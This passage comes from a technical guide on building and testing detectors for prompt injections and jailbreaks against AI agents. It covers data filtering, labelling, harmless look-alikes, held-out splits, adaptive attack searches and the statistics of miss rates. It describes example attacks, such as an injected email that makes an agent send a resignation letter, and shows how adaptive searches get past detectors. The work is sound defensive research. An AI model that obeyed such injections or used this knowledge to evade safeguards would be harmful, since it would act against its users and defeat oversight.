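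The number of test attacks matters too. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between miss rates of 27.5% and 47.5%, a test needs about 90 independent attacks per detector. For miss rates of 20% and 25%, it needs about 1,100. Searching for that many attacks against full agents is resource-intensive, but a detector can score thousands of stored attacks without running the agent.

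## How does a successful attack become training data for a detector?

Suppose a developer's search has found the resignation email described earlier, and the developer wants a detector to catch it and others like it. The detector will learn whatever distinguishes the training examples labeled "attack" from the rest, so adding such emails carelessly could teach it to flag ordinary mail about leaving a job. The developer therefore has to check the attack, remove copies of it, label the right part of the email and add harmless counterparts before retraining the detector and choosing a new threshold.

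Anthropic documented much of this work in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), which describes training detectors to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model of that time. One detector read users' inputs and another read the model's outputs. They targeted jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the work did not cover prompt injections or agents. A language model wrote most of the training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An automated red team supplied a small additional part.

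### Confirming the attack and its goal

An agent may behave differently each time it runs, and judges make mistakes, so the developer should repeat the attack several times. Running the same task with a clean inbox shows whether the email caused the resignation letter.

A detector should usually flag an injection even if it fails, because the text is still an attempt to take over the agent. Confirming success is useful because a search rewrites its candidates many times, and some rewrites remove the attack. The result may be an odd but harmless email, which shouldn't be labeled as an attack.

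Sharma and colleagues built a red-team program for jailbreaks that used a language model to outline a whole conversation and then fill in each stage, producing long, multi-turn attacks. Other models checked that the target's reply was harmful and not a refusal, and the program kept the successful attacks as examples for later attempts. But training on every attack that passed these checks made the detectors flag too many harmless prompts. Many of the attacks had drifted from the forbidden question they started with, so the target had answered a different question. Adding these attacks to the training data lowered the detectors' scores on automated tests.

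To address this, the researchers got a reference answer by putting the original question to a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer without refusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether the reply to the attack contained enough of the reference answer's information, and the program kept only the attacks that passed. An agent developer can often use a simpler check, such as code that looks for a resignation letter in the chief executive's simulated inbox.

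The developer must separately check whether the attack's goal is harmful, because searches often use harmless stand-ins for real goals. An injection that makes the agent end its summary with a particular word exposes a weakness, but ordinary documents also contain instructions, such as a form that asks for replies in French. The developer has to decide whether the detector should flag every instruction that might reach the agent or only those that would harm the user, and then label all the data by that rule. The correct label can also depend on what the user asked for. If the user had told the agent to follow a colleague's email about a resignation, the same instructions could be legitimate. A detector that receives only the email can't tell these cases apart, so such examples belong in the training data of a detector that also receives the user's request.

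### Removing copies

The search has probably produced dozens of versions of the resignation email, and each one adds to the training loss. If the data contains 500 versions, this attack has 500 times as much weight in the loss as an attack that appears once.

A common way to find near-duplicates is to compare short sequences of words. If A and B are the sets of three-word sequences in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

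J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two emails have 40 sequences each and share 36, they contain 44 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 36/44, or 0.82. A developer might discard one email from any pair above 0.8. Comparing every pair takes a long time, since 8,000 attacks form about 32 million pairs. MinHash reduces the number of comparisons by giving each text a short numerical signature. Similar texts tend to have matching signatures, so the program compares only texts whose signatures partly match.

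*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper from Ant Group, uses this method to build a family of detectors that check users' requests to agents and the agents' responses. The program removes near-duplicates within the risky texts and within the harmless texts, but not across the two sets. Pairs of risky and harmless texts that differ by only a few words are valuable because the detector can tell them apart only by learning what makes one of them risky.

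Removing similarly worded attacks won't stop one strategy from dominating the training data, and some rewordings may help a small classifier. Capping the number of examples of each kind of attack is a reasonable compromise. SingGuard's second round of data generation kept about 1,000 examples for each of 185 kinds of risk, balanced across the language models that had written them.

### Labelling the right part

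The resignation email may reach the detector in the middle of a long thread. PIGuard, the openly available detector that Liu tested on AgentDojo, was developed with a limit of 512 tokens per input. A thread of 8,192 tokens fills 16 windows of that size, and a short injection may sit entirely within one. If the developer labels all 16 as "attack", 15 labels are wrong, and the detector learns to flag office correspondence. The program that inserts the injection can record its position and label the right window automatically.

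The developer labels individual tool calls when training a detector that checks proposed actions. In the resignation case, the agent had good reason to open the inbox, and the harmful call was the one that sent the letter. Labelling the whole run as an attack would teach the detector to flag calls that only read mail.

Labels are harder to assign when a detector has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. The training data in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, had one label for each complete exchange between user and model. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless passage and only one turns harmful later. A standard loss applied at every token trains the detector to score the passage 1 in the harmful exchange and 0 in the other. A score of 0.5 minimizes the loss, although the passage is harmless in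 both.

They were training a probe, and they gave each position t in the text a weight:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

Here z_t is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, σ converts it to a probability, y is the label of the exchange, and BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. If a harmful exchange has scores of −4, −3 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. The first two positions, where the exchange is still harmless, hardly affect the loss, so the probe can keep scoring them as harmless. If a harmless exchange has the same scores, the 3 is an error and gets nearly all the weight. The heavy penalty makes sense because a single false flag would cut off the rest of a harmless reply. On stored jailbreaks about weapons, combining the weighting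 with the averaging let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The same loss might help a developer who knows only that an agent's run ended badly, but an agent's actions may signal harm less clearly than text about weapons does.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

The training data now needs harmless examples that resemble the resignation email. These might include a real resignation letter, a manager's request to redraft one, and a newsletter that describes prompt injection.

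Sharma and colleagues added red-team attacks to the training data, along with nearly as many harmless conversations on the same subjects, such as one asking whether international law bans chemical weapons. The red team produced only harmful examples, so training on those alone would have taught the detector to link the whole subject with harm. The attacks and harmless conversations together usually made up less than 2% of the training samples.

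*SingGuard-NSFA* uses 74 openly available language models to write its data in pairs. Each model receives a definition of a risk and writes risky texts, each with a harmless text that shares its surface features. Another model labels every text, and the program discards any text whose label differs from the intended one. A larger model later checks the remaining texts.

Each risk domain has its own small classifier, trained on at most three negative examples for every positive one. The classifier for injections and jailbreaks had 106,265 positive examples. Its negative examples were 88,400 texts that only resembled attacks, 99,724 that showed other risks and 115,197 general harmless texts. The texts showing other risks train the classifier to recognise injections and jailbreaks rather than flag anything suspicious.

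The SingGuard team's largest detector had an F1 of 96.95 (out of 100) on the team's own benchmark, compared with 84.76 for the best competitor. On examples adapted from five public collections, the scores were 91.29 and 84.67. The published precision and recall imply that the team's detector flagged about 4% of the harmless texts in its own benchmark but about a third of those from the public collections, where the competitor flagged nearly three quarters. The harmless texts in security benchmarks are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic, but a false-positive rate of one in three is still a serious weakness. The team didn't compare the pairs with unpaired data, so it's unclear how much the pairs helped. The risky texts also came from written definitions, not from attacks that had worked on an agent.

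### False alarms from trigger words

In *InjecGuard*, the paper that introduced PIGuard under that name, Li and Liu (2024) found that openly available detectors often flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "ignore". To measure this, they built NotInject, the set of 339 harmless sentences that Hashmi and colleagues later used. Equal numbers of sentences contain one, two and three trigger words. One widely used detector flagged 43% of the sentences and another flagged 99%.

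To remedy a trained detector's bias against certain tokens, developers first feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an injection, so any flagged token reveals a bias. A language model then writes 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and the developers add these sentences to the training data and retrain the detector.

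The table shows the effect of each change. Its third row uses an attack detection rate worked out from the published average.

| Training | Attacks caught | False positives, other harmless inputs | False positives, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 70.2% | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| Plus attacks in 17 formats | 76.0% | 18.6% | 35.7% |
| Plus trigger-word sentences, with further fine-tuning | 74.8% | 17.9% | 31.9% |
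| The same data, retrained from scratch | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

The attacks in the second row imitated formats such as spreadsheets and log files. They made up only about 0.6% of the training data (435 examples), yet the false positive rate on NotInject rose by 11 percentage points. Some of that increase could be random variation between training runs, but it fits what Sharma and colleagues saw when they added too many unfiltered attacks. The last two rows suggest that a detector may keep a shortcut it has already learned if the developer only fine-tunes it on the new examples. Retraining from scratch is practical for a model of PIGuard's size.

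The improvement on NotInject probably somewhat overstates the real gain, because the same language model wrote the test sentences and the new training sentences from similar instructions. PIGuard also raised many false alarms in Liu's AgentDojo tests, which suggests that removing trigger-word bias in short sentences doesn't solve the false alarm problem for agents.

More recent detectors still have some of this bias. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a detector called Granite flagged 2 of the 113 NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Two other detectors flagged none of the sentences. A detector that never flags anything would do equally well on this test, so a developer has to read such results together with the detection rate.

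*CAPTURE* (2025) puts trigger words into harmless requests that suit a particular application, such as one about films or stocks, and trains on 339 of them. For an email agent, the equivalent would be harmless messages written like the users' own mail, which are closer than isolated sentences to what the detector will have to judge.

### How a cue can mislead

A phrase that predicts attacks well in the training data can predict them poorly when the detector is in use. Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless emails, and a certain phrase appears in 900 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless emails. In this training set, 900 of the 910 examples with the phrase, or about 99%, are attacks.

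Now suppose that only one input in 10,000 is an attack in use, and that the phrase still appears in 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack | phrase) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.083

Among a million inputs, the phrase appears in 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages, so about 8% of the inputs that contain it are attacks.

In both settings, the phrase multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.001, or 900. The results differ because the starting odds are 1 to 10 in the training set and 1 to 9,999 in use. The developer can correct for this by raising the detector's threshold. If the detector's score is the natural logarithm of the odds, the developer has to raise the threshold by ln(1/10) − ln(1/9,999), or about 6.9, so that the detector flags at the same actual probability.

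Adjusting the threshold can't correct for a phrase that is much more common in harmless mail than the training data suggests. At a company that uses the phrase in its own notices, it might appear in 2% of harmless messages. The phrase would then multiply the odds of an attack by only 45, and fewer than one in 200 messages containing it would be attacks. A detector trained on the original data would still treat the phrase as if it multiplied the odds by 900. Raising the threshold enough to stop flagging the company's notices would also make the detector miss attacks with weaker cues.

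Look-alikes can correct this. If the developer adds 900 harmless emails that contain the phrase, it appears in 910 of 10,900 harmless examples and multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 11, so the detector has to rely more on other features. But if the phrase really is rare in harmless mail, the detector will give too little weight to a useful cue. This may partly explain why detection fell on one attack dataset when Hashmi and colleagues added look-alikes to their training data.

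The right number of look-alikes therefore depends on how often similar messages occur in real traffic and how badly the current detector handles them. A developer can estimate this by reading a sample of the detector's false alarms. It makes sense to train detectors with several different shares of red-team data and look-alikes, then compare them at the same false-positive rate.

Look-alikes can also be too close to the attacks. Sharma and colleagues left all of the automated red team's data out of the later version of the 2025 system because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier. The SingGuard team's repeated label checks should reduce this problem, but they also discard some correctly labelled examples that are difficult for another model.

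### Setting the threshold again

Retraining changes the detector's scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the same false-positive rate. To set a new one, the developer scores harmless inputs that were not used in training. If the false-positive limit is 0.1% and there are 100,000 such inputs, no more than 100 of them can reach the threshold. These inputs should be a sample of real traffic, because a set full of harmless inputs that resemble attacks would push the threshold too high.

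Sharma and colleagues had to set the input and output thresholds together. They tried many combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on false positives. The complete system could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on public multi-turn conversations. It could have a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn conversations, and an increase of up to 5 points on a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

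When the false-positive rate is fixed in this way, training on harmless data can help a detector catch more attacks. If the detector gives lower scores to harmless inputs, the developer can lower the threshold and detect more attacks without exceeding the false-positive limit. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples from a list of harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already included ordinary harmless text.

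### What the 2025 system achieved

Sharma and colleagues published results for two main versions of the system, and only one of them had learned from the automated red team.

A public bounty programme tested that version. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use. A smaller, improved version, also trained with red-team data, refused about 1.74%. It resisted a sample of the participants' prompts better than the original did, although nobody had designed attacks against it.

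The more practical results come from detectors for chemical-weapons information, which were trained without the automated red team's data. The system blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts with these detectors, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. The detectors caused 19 more refusals in 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. However, they flagged 26% of a set of advanced but legitimate chemistry questions.

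Neither set of results isolates the effect of automated red teaming. Sharma and colleagues say the data it produced improved the classifiers in the bounty system, but the bounty programme tested that system as a whole, and the later system differed from it in constitution, size and amount of training data. Their work is better evidence about how to filter the attacks that red teaming finds than about how much training on those attacks improves a detector.

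### What changed in 2026

By January 2026, Anthropic had found that some attacks could get past detectors that checked inputs and outputs separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with one detector that reads each reply along with the conversation before it. This took more compute, so they added a lighter detector in front to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first detector is a probe on activations that the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, already computes. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

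In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One detector for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
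| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in computation given in the paper's abstract is relative to the compute-heavy detector in the second row. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The paper also compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but Anthropic's reconstruction of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two middle systems had lower rates than the final one.

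The improvement in robustness is less certain than the reduction in cost. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but even at that rate they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests.

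These improvements came largely from giving the detector more context and using the compute-heavy classifier less often, so we can learn little from them about automated red teaming. Cunningham and colleagues trained the detectors on synthetic data of the kind used in 2025, and they mention automated red teaming as a future way to improve that data.

### Conditions for releasing a retrained detector

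A retrained detector may be worse than the one it replaces, so the developer should set conditions for its release before seeing the results. One condition is a limit on false positives in current traffic. A developer can measure false positives through shadow deployment, in which the new detector scores live inputs without blocking any. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with their final system. Some of the flagged inputs may be real attacks, so people still have to read a sample to estimate how many are false positives. For an agent, the limit should apply to whole tasks as well as single inputs, since false positives add up over a task's many tool outputs.

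The new detector should also keep catching the attacks that the old one caught. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests to find kinds of attack that a new version handles worse despite a better overall score. Suppose a test has 900 attacks that use strategy A and 100 that use strategy B, and the old detector catches 93% of each. A new one that catches 98% of A and 60% of B has a higher overall rate, 94.2%, but it misses 40 of the B attacks, up from 7. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum detection rate for each strategy. The old attacks should also stay in the training data, for the same reason as when attacker and detector train together.

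Tests on stored examples don't cover the software around the detector. During the 2025 bounty programme, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output detector had flagged a reply, and one report looked like a fully successful attack until Anthropic found the bug. An agent has a similar risk if a tool call can run before the detector returns its result. The developer should therefore attack the complete system before release. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting, so people as well as programs should carry out these attacks. The developer should also keep the previous detector and its threshold ready, to switch back quickly if false alarms rise or an old attack starts working again.

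## How are hard cases used to test a detector before release?

Developers train a detector on only some of the attacks the search found and, before release, measure how many of the others it catches. If they trained it on every attack, they would have no new attacks to test it on. The test result depends heavily on which attacks they hold out.

### Near-copies in a random split

If a random 20% of the attacks are held out for testing, a detector that has only memorised wordings will score well, because nearly every test attack will have a near-copy in the training data. This happens because a search produces attacks in families, such as the dozens of versions of the resignation email. If a test attack has one near-copy in the collection, that copy has an 80% chance of landing in the training set. With two near-copies, the chance that at least one lands there is 96%, and with five it is 99.97%.

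*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in security research on language models, found some form of leakage from test data into training data in 57% of the papers it reviewed. To measure the effect, the researchers trained models to find vulnerabilities in code and added 20% of the test set to the training data, which raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. The leaked examples were exact copies and the task was different, so the figure is only a rough guide to how near-copies of injections would affect a detector's score.

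The remedy is to keep each family of related examples on one side of the data split, instead of assigning attacks individually. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim keep every paraphrase and disguised version of an attack on the same side. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies injections that wait for a trigger, keeps each such injection on the same side as its near-identical ordinary version.

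Related prompts are harder to spot when they come from different collections. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checks for them in two ways. The first check counts the test prompts that share a 13-word sequence with the training data. The second finds each test prompt's nearest neighbour in the training data by embedding similarity and counts the pairs that score above 0.70 and above 0.85. The second check matters because two collections can paraphrase the same template with almost no shared phrases.

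Some leakage is outside the developer's control. *Gate AI* (2026) points out that public collections such as BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, are almost certainly in the pretraining data of the language models that developers turn into detectors. Only attacks written after a model's training cutoff avoid this problem.

### Stricter splits

Training and test attacks may come from the same source even when no test attack is copied into the training data. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half, and none of the test half appeared in PIGuard's data. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the test-half attacks, slightly below the 97.9% it caught when Liu included both halves. On AgentDojo it caught 2.1%. The two halves of BIPIA come from the same generator and sit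 in the same kinds of emails, tables and code, so the test half was very easy for a detector trained on the other half.

A developer can make the test harder in several ways.

| What the developer holds out | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Every attack that uses a certain strategy | Whether the detector catches an unfamiliar way of manipulating the agent |
| Every attack from one generator, such as a search program or a group of people | Whether it relies on one attacker's habits |
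| A whole dataset | Whether it relies on one dataset's format and subjects |
| A task domain, such as coding | Whether detection carries over to other tools and content |
| The strongest attacks | Whether training on weaker attacks prepares it for stronger ones |
| Attacks first seen after a certain date | Whether it keeps up as attackers change |

These overlap in practice. A held-out dataset usually has both a new generator and new kinds of content, so a low score on it doesn't show which of them caused it.

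In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much detector results change when whole datasets are held out of training. Fomin tested the activation probes mentioned earlier on 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless text. When the training and test examples came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the area was 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

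Fomin attributes the gap to detectors learning regularities within each dataset that don't carry over to others. The datasets are easy to tell apart: a classifier that Fomin trained to name a text's source was right 96.6% of the time. Recognising the source helps a detector most when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless text, as eleven of them do. But the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both, so those eleven don't account for it. The best of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried gained 0.7 points. Holding out datasets also requires a separate training run for each one. If the developer then trains the final detector on everything, the scores describe the training method, not the detector users will get.

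### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI combined several of these splits when it tested GPT-5.6, an agent trained on GPT-Red's attacks. No separate detector took part.

Wallace and colleagues split the attacks by strength, measured by how often each one succeeded over several trials against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search and function calling. In addition, they held out the whole domain of agentic coding, in which the agent works with files, code repositories and other software tools.

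GPT-5.6's robustness, the average rate at which it withstood the attacks, ended above 50% on all of these held-out sets and reached 89% on the best. Because the sets consist of attacks that had worked before, these figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Successful attacks may also not account for the whole shortfall from 100%. Wallace and colleagues warn that wrong labels, ambiguous cases and faulty rewards can stop any model from getting a perfect score, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

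The stronger and weaker halves also came from the same attacker in the same environments, so they probably share many strategies. That makes the strength split a weak test of performance on new strategies. The coding test is more demanding because the agent had seen no attacks in that setting, although GPT-Red also wrote the coding attacks.

A developer who copies the strength split should retest the old model on the stronger half before claiming an improvement. Suppose every attack has a 50% chance of success and the developer tries each one four times. The half with the best results will show an average success rate of 69% through luck alone. New trials on the same model would average 50%, so without them the developer would wrongly credit training with the 19-point drop. For a detector, it makes more sense to rank attacks by an earlier detector's scores than by their success against the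 agent, since an attack that often beats the agent may still be easy to flag.

In another test, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red use its query tool to create fresh attacks on each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, in an internal copy of the scenarios from the 2025 competition. The attack success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This rate is an average over attempts, so, like PISmith's rate for single attempts, it doesn't show how many scenarios GPT-Red could break with more tries.

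The exercise left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the rate is probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with the same attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from this attacker, and a different attacker might do better.

Wallace and colleagues also replayed the attacks people wrote for the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though one was recorded as a success until a human check overruled it. This test is valuable because it is the only indirect-injection test with attacks that GPT-Red didn't write, but the people who wrote them couldn't revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

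### Attacks collected from real websites

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind AutoInject) is the most informative recent test for detectors. Its 38,675 pairs of pages are based on pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The injections come from live websites in 32,187 pairs and from an earlier benchmark in the rest. The researchers left each injection unchanged, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and paired the rewritten page with a copy that has no injection. The two pages are otherwise the same, so a detector can't tell them apart by topic or layout.

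The paper gives no rule for dividing the pairs into 29,500 for training and 9,175 for testing, though both pages of a pair are always in the same set. Some test injections may therefore be rewordings of training ones. Exact repeats are rare, since at least 30,552 of the 32,187 website injections have distinct texts.

The way the researchers found the injections probably makes the test too easy. A page became a candidate only if an existing classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then each voted twice on whether it contained an injection, and the page needed four of the six votes. An injection that current models don't recognise would rarely have made it into the benchmark.

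Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. If f(x⁺) is the detector's raw score for the attacked page and f(x⁻) its score for the clean copy, the loss is

L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · ln(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

The first part is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label. The second is large unless the attacked page scores well above its clean copy. For the text detector, the margin m is 0.5 and the weight λ is 0.75. If the attacked page scores 2.0 and the clean copy 1.8, the logarithm in the second part is 0.85. If the clean copy scores −2.0 instead, the logarithm is 0.03. The detector therefore gains little by giving a high score to everything on a suspicious-looking site.

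The table gives the text detector's results at two thresholds. The researchers chose these thresholds using separate pairs from the training set before they scored the test pages. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates. Agents read web pages as HTML, as Markdown (plain text with light formatting) or as an accessibility tree (a structured outline like those screen readers use).

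| Form of the page | False positives, standard threshold | Attacks caught | False positives, strict threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 1.35% | 97.9% | 0.83% | 97.2% |
| Markdown | 7.40% | 93.8% | 0.88% | 83.5% |
| Accessibility tree | 5.77% | 91.9% | 1.24% | 83.5% |

The drop in F1 understates how many more attacks the detector misses at the strict threshold. On Markdown, F1 fell only from 93.26 to 90.58 (out of 100), while the share of attacks missed rose from 6.2% to 16.5%. On HTML, the same detector scores almost equally well at either threshold, so a developer has to test it on the page format that the agent reads.

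Of the large models that Chen and colleagues prompted to act as detectors, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1, about 91, but it flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it had trained on pages from this benchmark and the large models hadn't. The comparison also can't show how much the pairing contributed.

The benchmark records when each website injection appeared, so a developer can train a detector on attacks up to a certain date and test it on later ones. Such a test would include some new kinds of attack, since the researchers had seen 481 combinations of attack type, place on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026.

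### Attacks flagged and attacks followed

Chen and colleagues also tested whether fifteen models would follow injections on pages they had flagged as attacked. Each model first classified a page as attacked or clean. In a separate run, it carried out a user's task on the same attacked page, and a judge model decided whether it had followed the injection even partly. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, while GPT-5.5 did so on 2%.

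So an agent's skill at recognising injections is poor evidence that it will resist them. The result also gives some support for running a separate detector, even one that uses the same model as the agent. However, many of these models flagged so many clean pages that they would be impractical as detectors. In a system with both an agent and a detector, the worrying cases are the other 2,853, in which the model followed an injection it hadn't flagged. A large share probably came from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model that missed and followed the injection on 19% of pages.

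A detector's score can also depend on whether the test attacks work. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the company Operant AI, scored successful and unsuccessful attacks separately. They adapted five methods that look for injections in a model's internal state and tried them on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model. An attack counted as successful if the model's reply materially followed the injected instruction. They measured performance as area under the ROC curve, with the same harmless inputs in every comparison.

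| Method and what it looks for | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe: signs that the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion: outside text that the model represents like system instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
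| J-Lens: concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield: signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens did better on the attacks that failed, and the other three did better on the attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves strong traces of its presence but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves weaker traces and influences the reply more.

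The choice of detector can depend on whether failed attacks are counted. On Gemma, 72% of the attacks failed, so the overall score mostly reflects failed attacks. PIShield scores 0.935 overall to Attention Tracker's 0.707, but on the successful attacks alone, Attention Tracker leads by 0.887 to 0.821. A detector prevents harm only when the attack would otherwise have worked, which is a good reason to report the score on successful attacks separately. The score on failed attacks still matters, because an attack that fails against the current agent may work after the developer changes its model.

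The pattern held on both models, but they are similar in size and were tested with only one prompt format. Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all made by the same recipe. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so the scores there may partly reflect the recipe's wording. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, so the recipe is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. An area under the curve also doesn't show how many attacks a method would catch at a low false-positive rate.

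### Testing against an attacker that adapts

Stored attacks don't change in response to the detector, so Chen and colleagues added an adaptive test. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and read pages as Markdown. For each of 1,024 tasks, a program started with the original injection and revised it for up to 64 attempts, using a record of the agent's behavior. The researchers ran the whole search once without a detector and once with BrowseSafe-Guard, which replaced any flagged page with a notice. They measured attack success rate as the share of tasks in which at least one attempt achieved the attacker's goal.

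| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, original injection only | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success rate, up to 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success rate, up to 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| The same, for goals that change files, messages or other data | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Users' tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

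The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections but lowered the success rate of the full search by only nine percentage points. Nearly all of the successful attacks were on pages that the detector had let through.

The detector made more difference against a less persistent attacker, reducing the success rate by 19 points at eight attempts. The search also had a detailed record of the agent's behaviour, which most outsiders wouldn't have. Whether the detector is worth using therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker is likely to get and how much they can observe. A developer should publish the success rate for several numbers of attempts, since a single figure wouldn't show how the detector's effect varies.

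The detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages in this test, close to its rate on Markdown at the standard threshold. As a result, users lost about one in fifteen of their ordinary tasks. The strict threshold would probably have saved many of those tasks, but it would also have let more attacks through.

The test also shows that a completed task does not prove the agent was safe. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks on the protected agent that changed data, the agent also completed the user's own task. A user would have seen the expected result and might not have noticed anything wrong.

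### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a detector catches all 300 attacks in a held-out test. If its true miss rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The test therefore rules out a miss rate much above 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, if the detector catches every attack, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of attacks.

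With 7,000 independent attacks and no misses, the bound would be 0.04%. But a search is more likely to produce something like 70 groups of 100 attacks, where each group consists of variations on one idea. A detector that catches one attack in a group will probably catch most of the others. If the groups have m attacks each and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, then n attacks carry about as much information as

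n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 7,000, m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, this is 7,000 / 50.5, or about 139.

| Correlation within groups | Equivalent number of independent attacks | Upper bound on the miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 642 | 0.47% |
| 0.5 | 139 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 70 | 4.2% |

At a correlation of 0.5, these 7,000 attacks are equivalent to about 139 independent ones. The bound is therefore about fifty times as high as a bound calculated from the raw count, and a test with 300 independent attacks would have been more informative. Writing another 100 variations for each group would leave the equivalent number at about 139, while doubling the number of groups would raise it to 277.

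The formula is an approximation here, because statisticians derived it for the precision of an average, not for a bound on rare events. A harder problem is that a test with no misses can't show how misses cluster. The developer can roughly estimate the correlation by raising the threshold until the detector starts to miss attacks, or by looking at the misses of an earlier version. If neither is possible, the safest option is to count each group as one attack, which gives the last row of the table.

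Even a correct bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks. A detector with a 1% bound on its miss rate might still miss every attack that uses a strategy absent from the test. If 10% of real attacks use that strategy, the detector misses at least 10% of real attacks. Once attackers discover that the strategy works, they'll use it more often, and the miss rate could approach 100% without any change in the detector or its test result.

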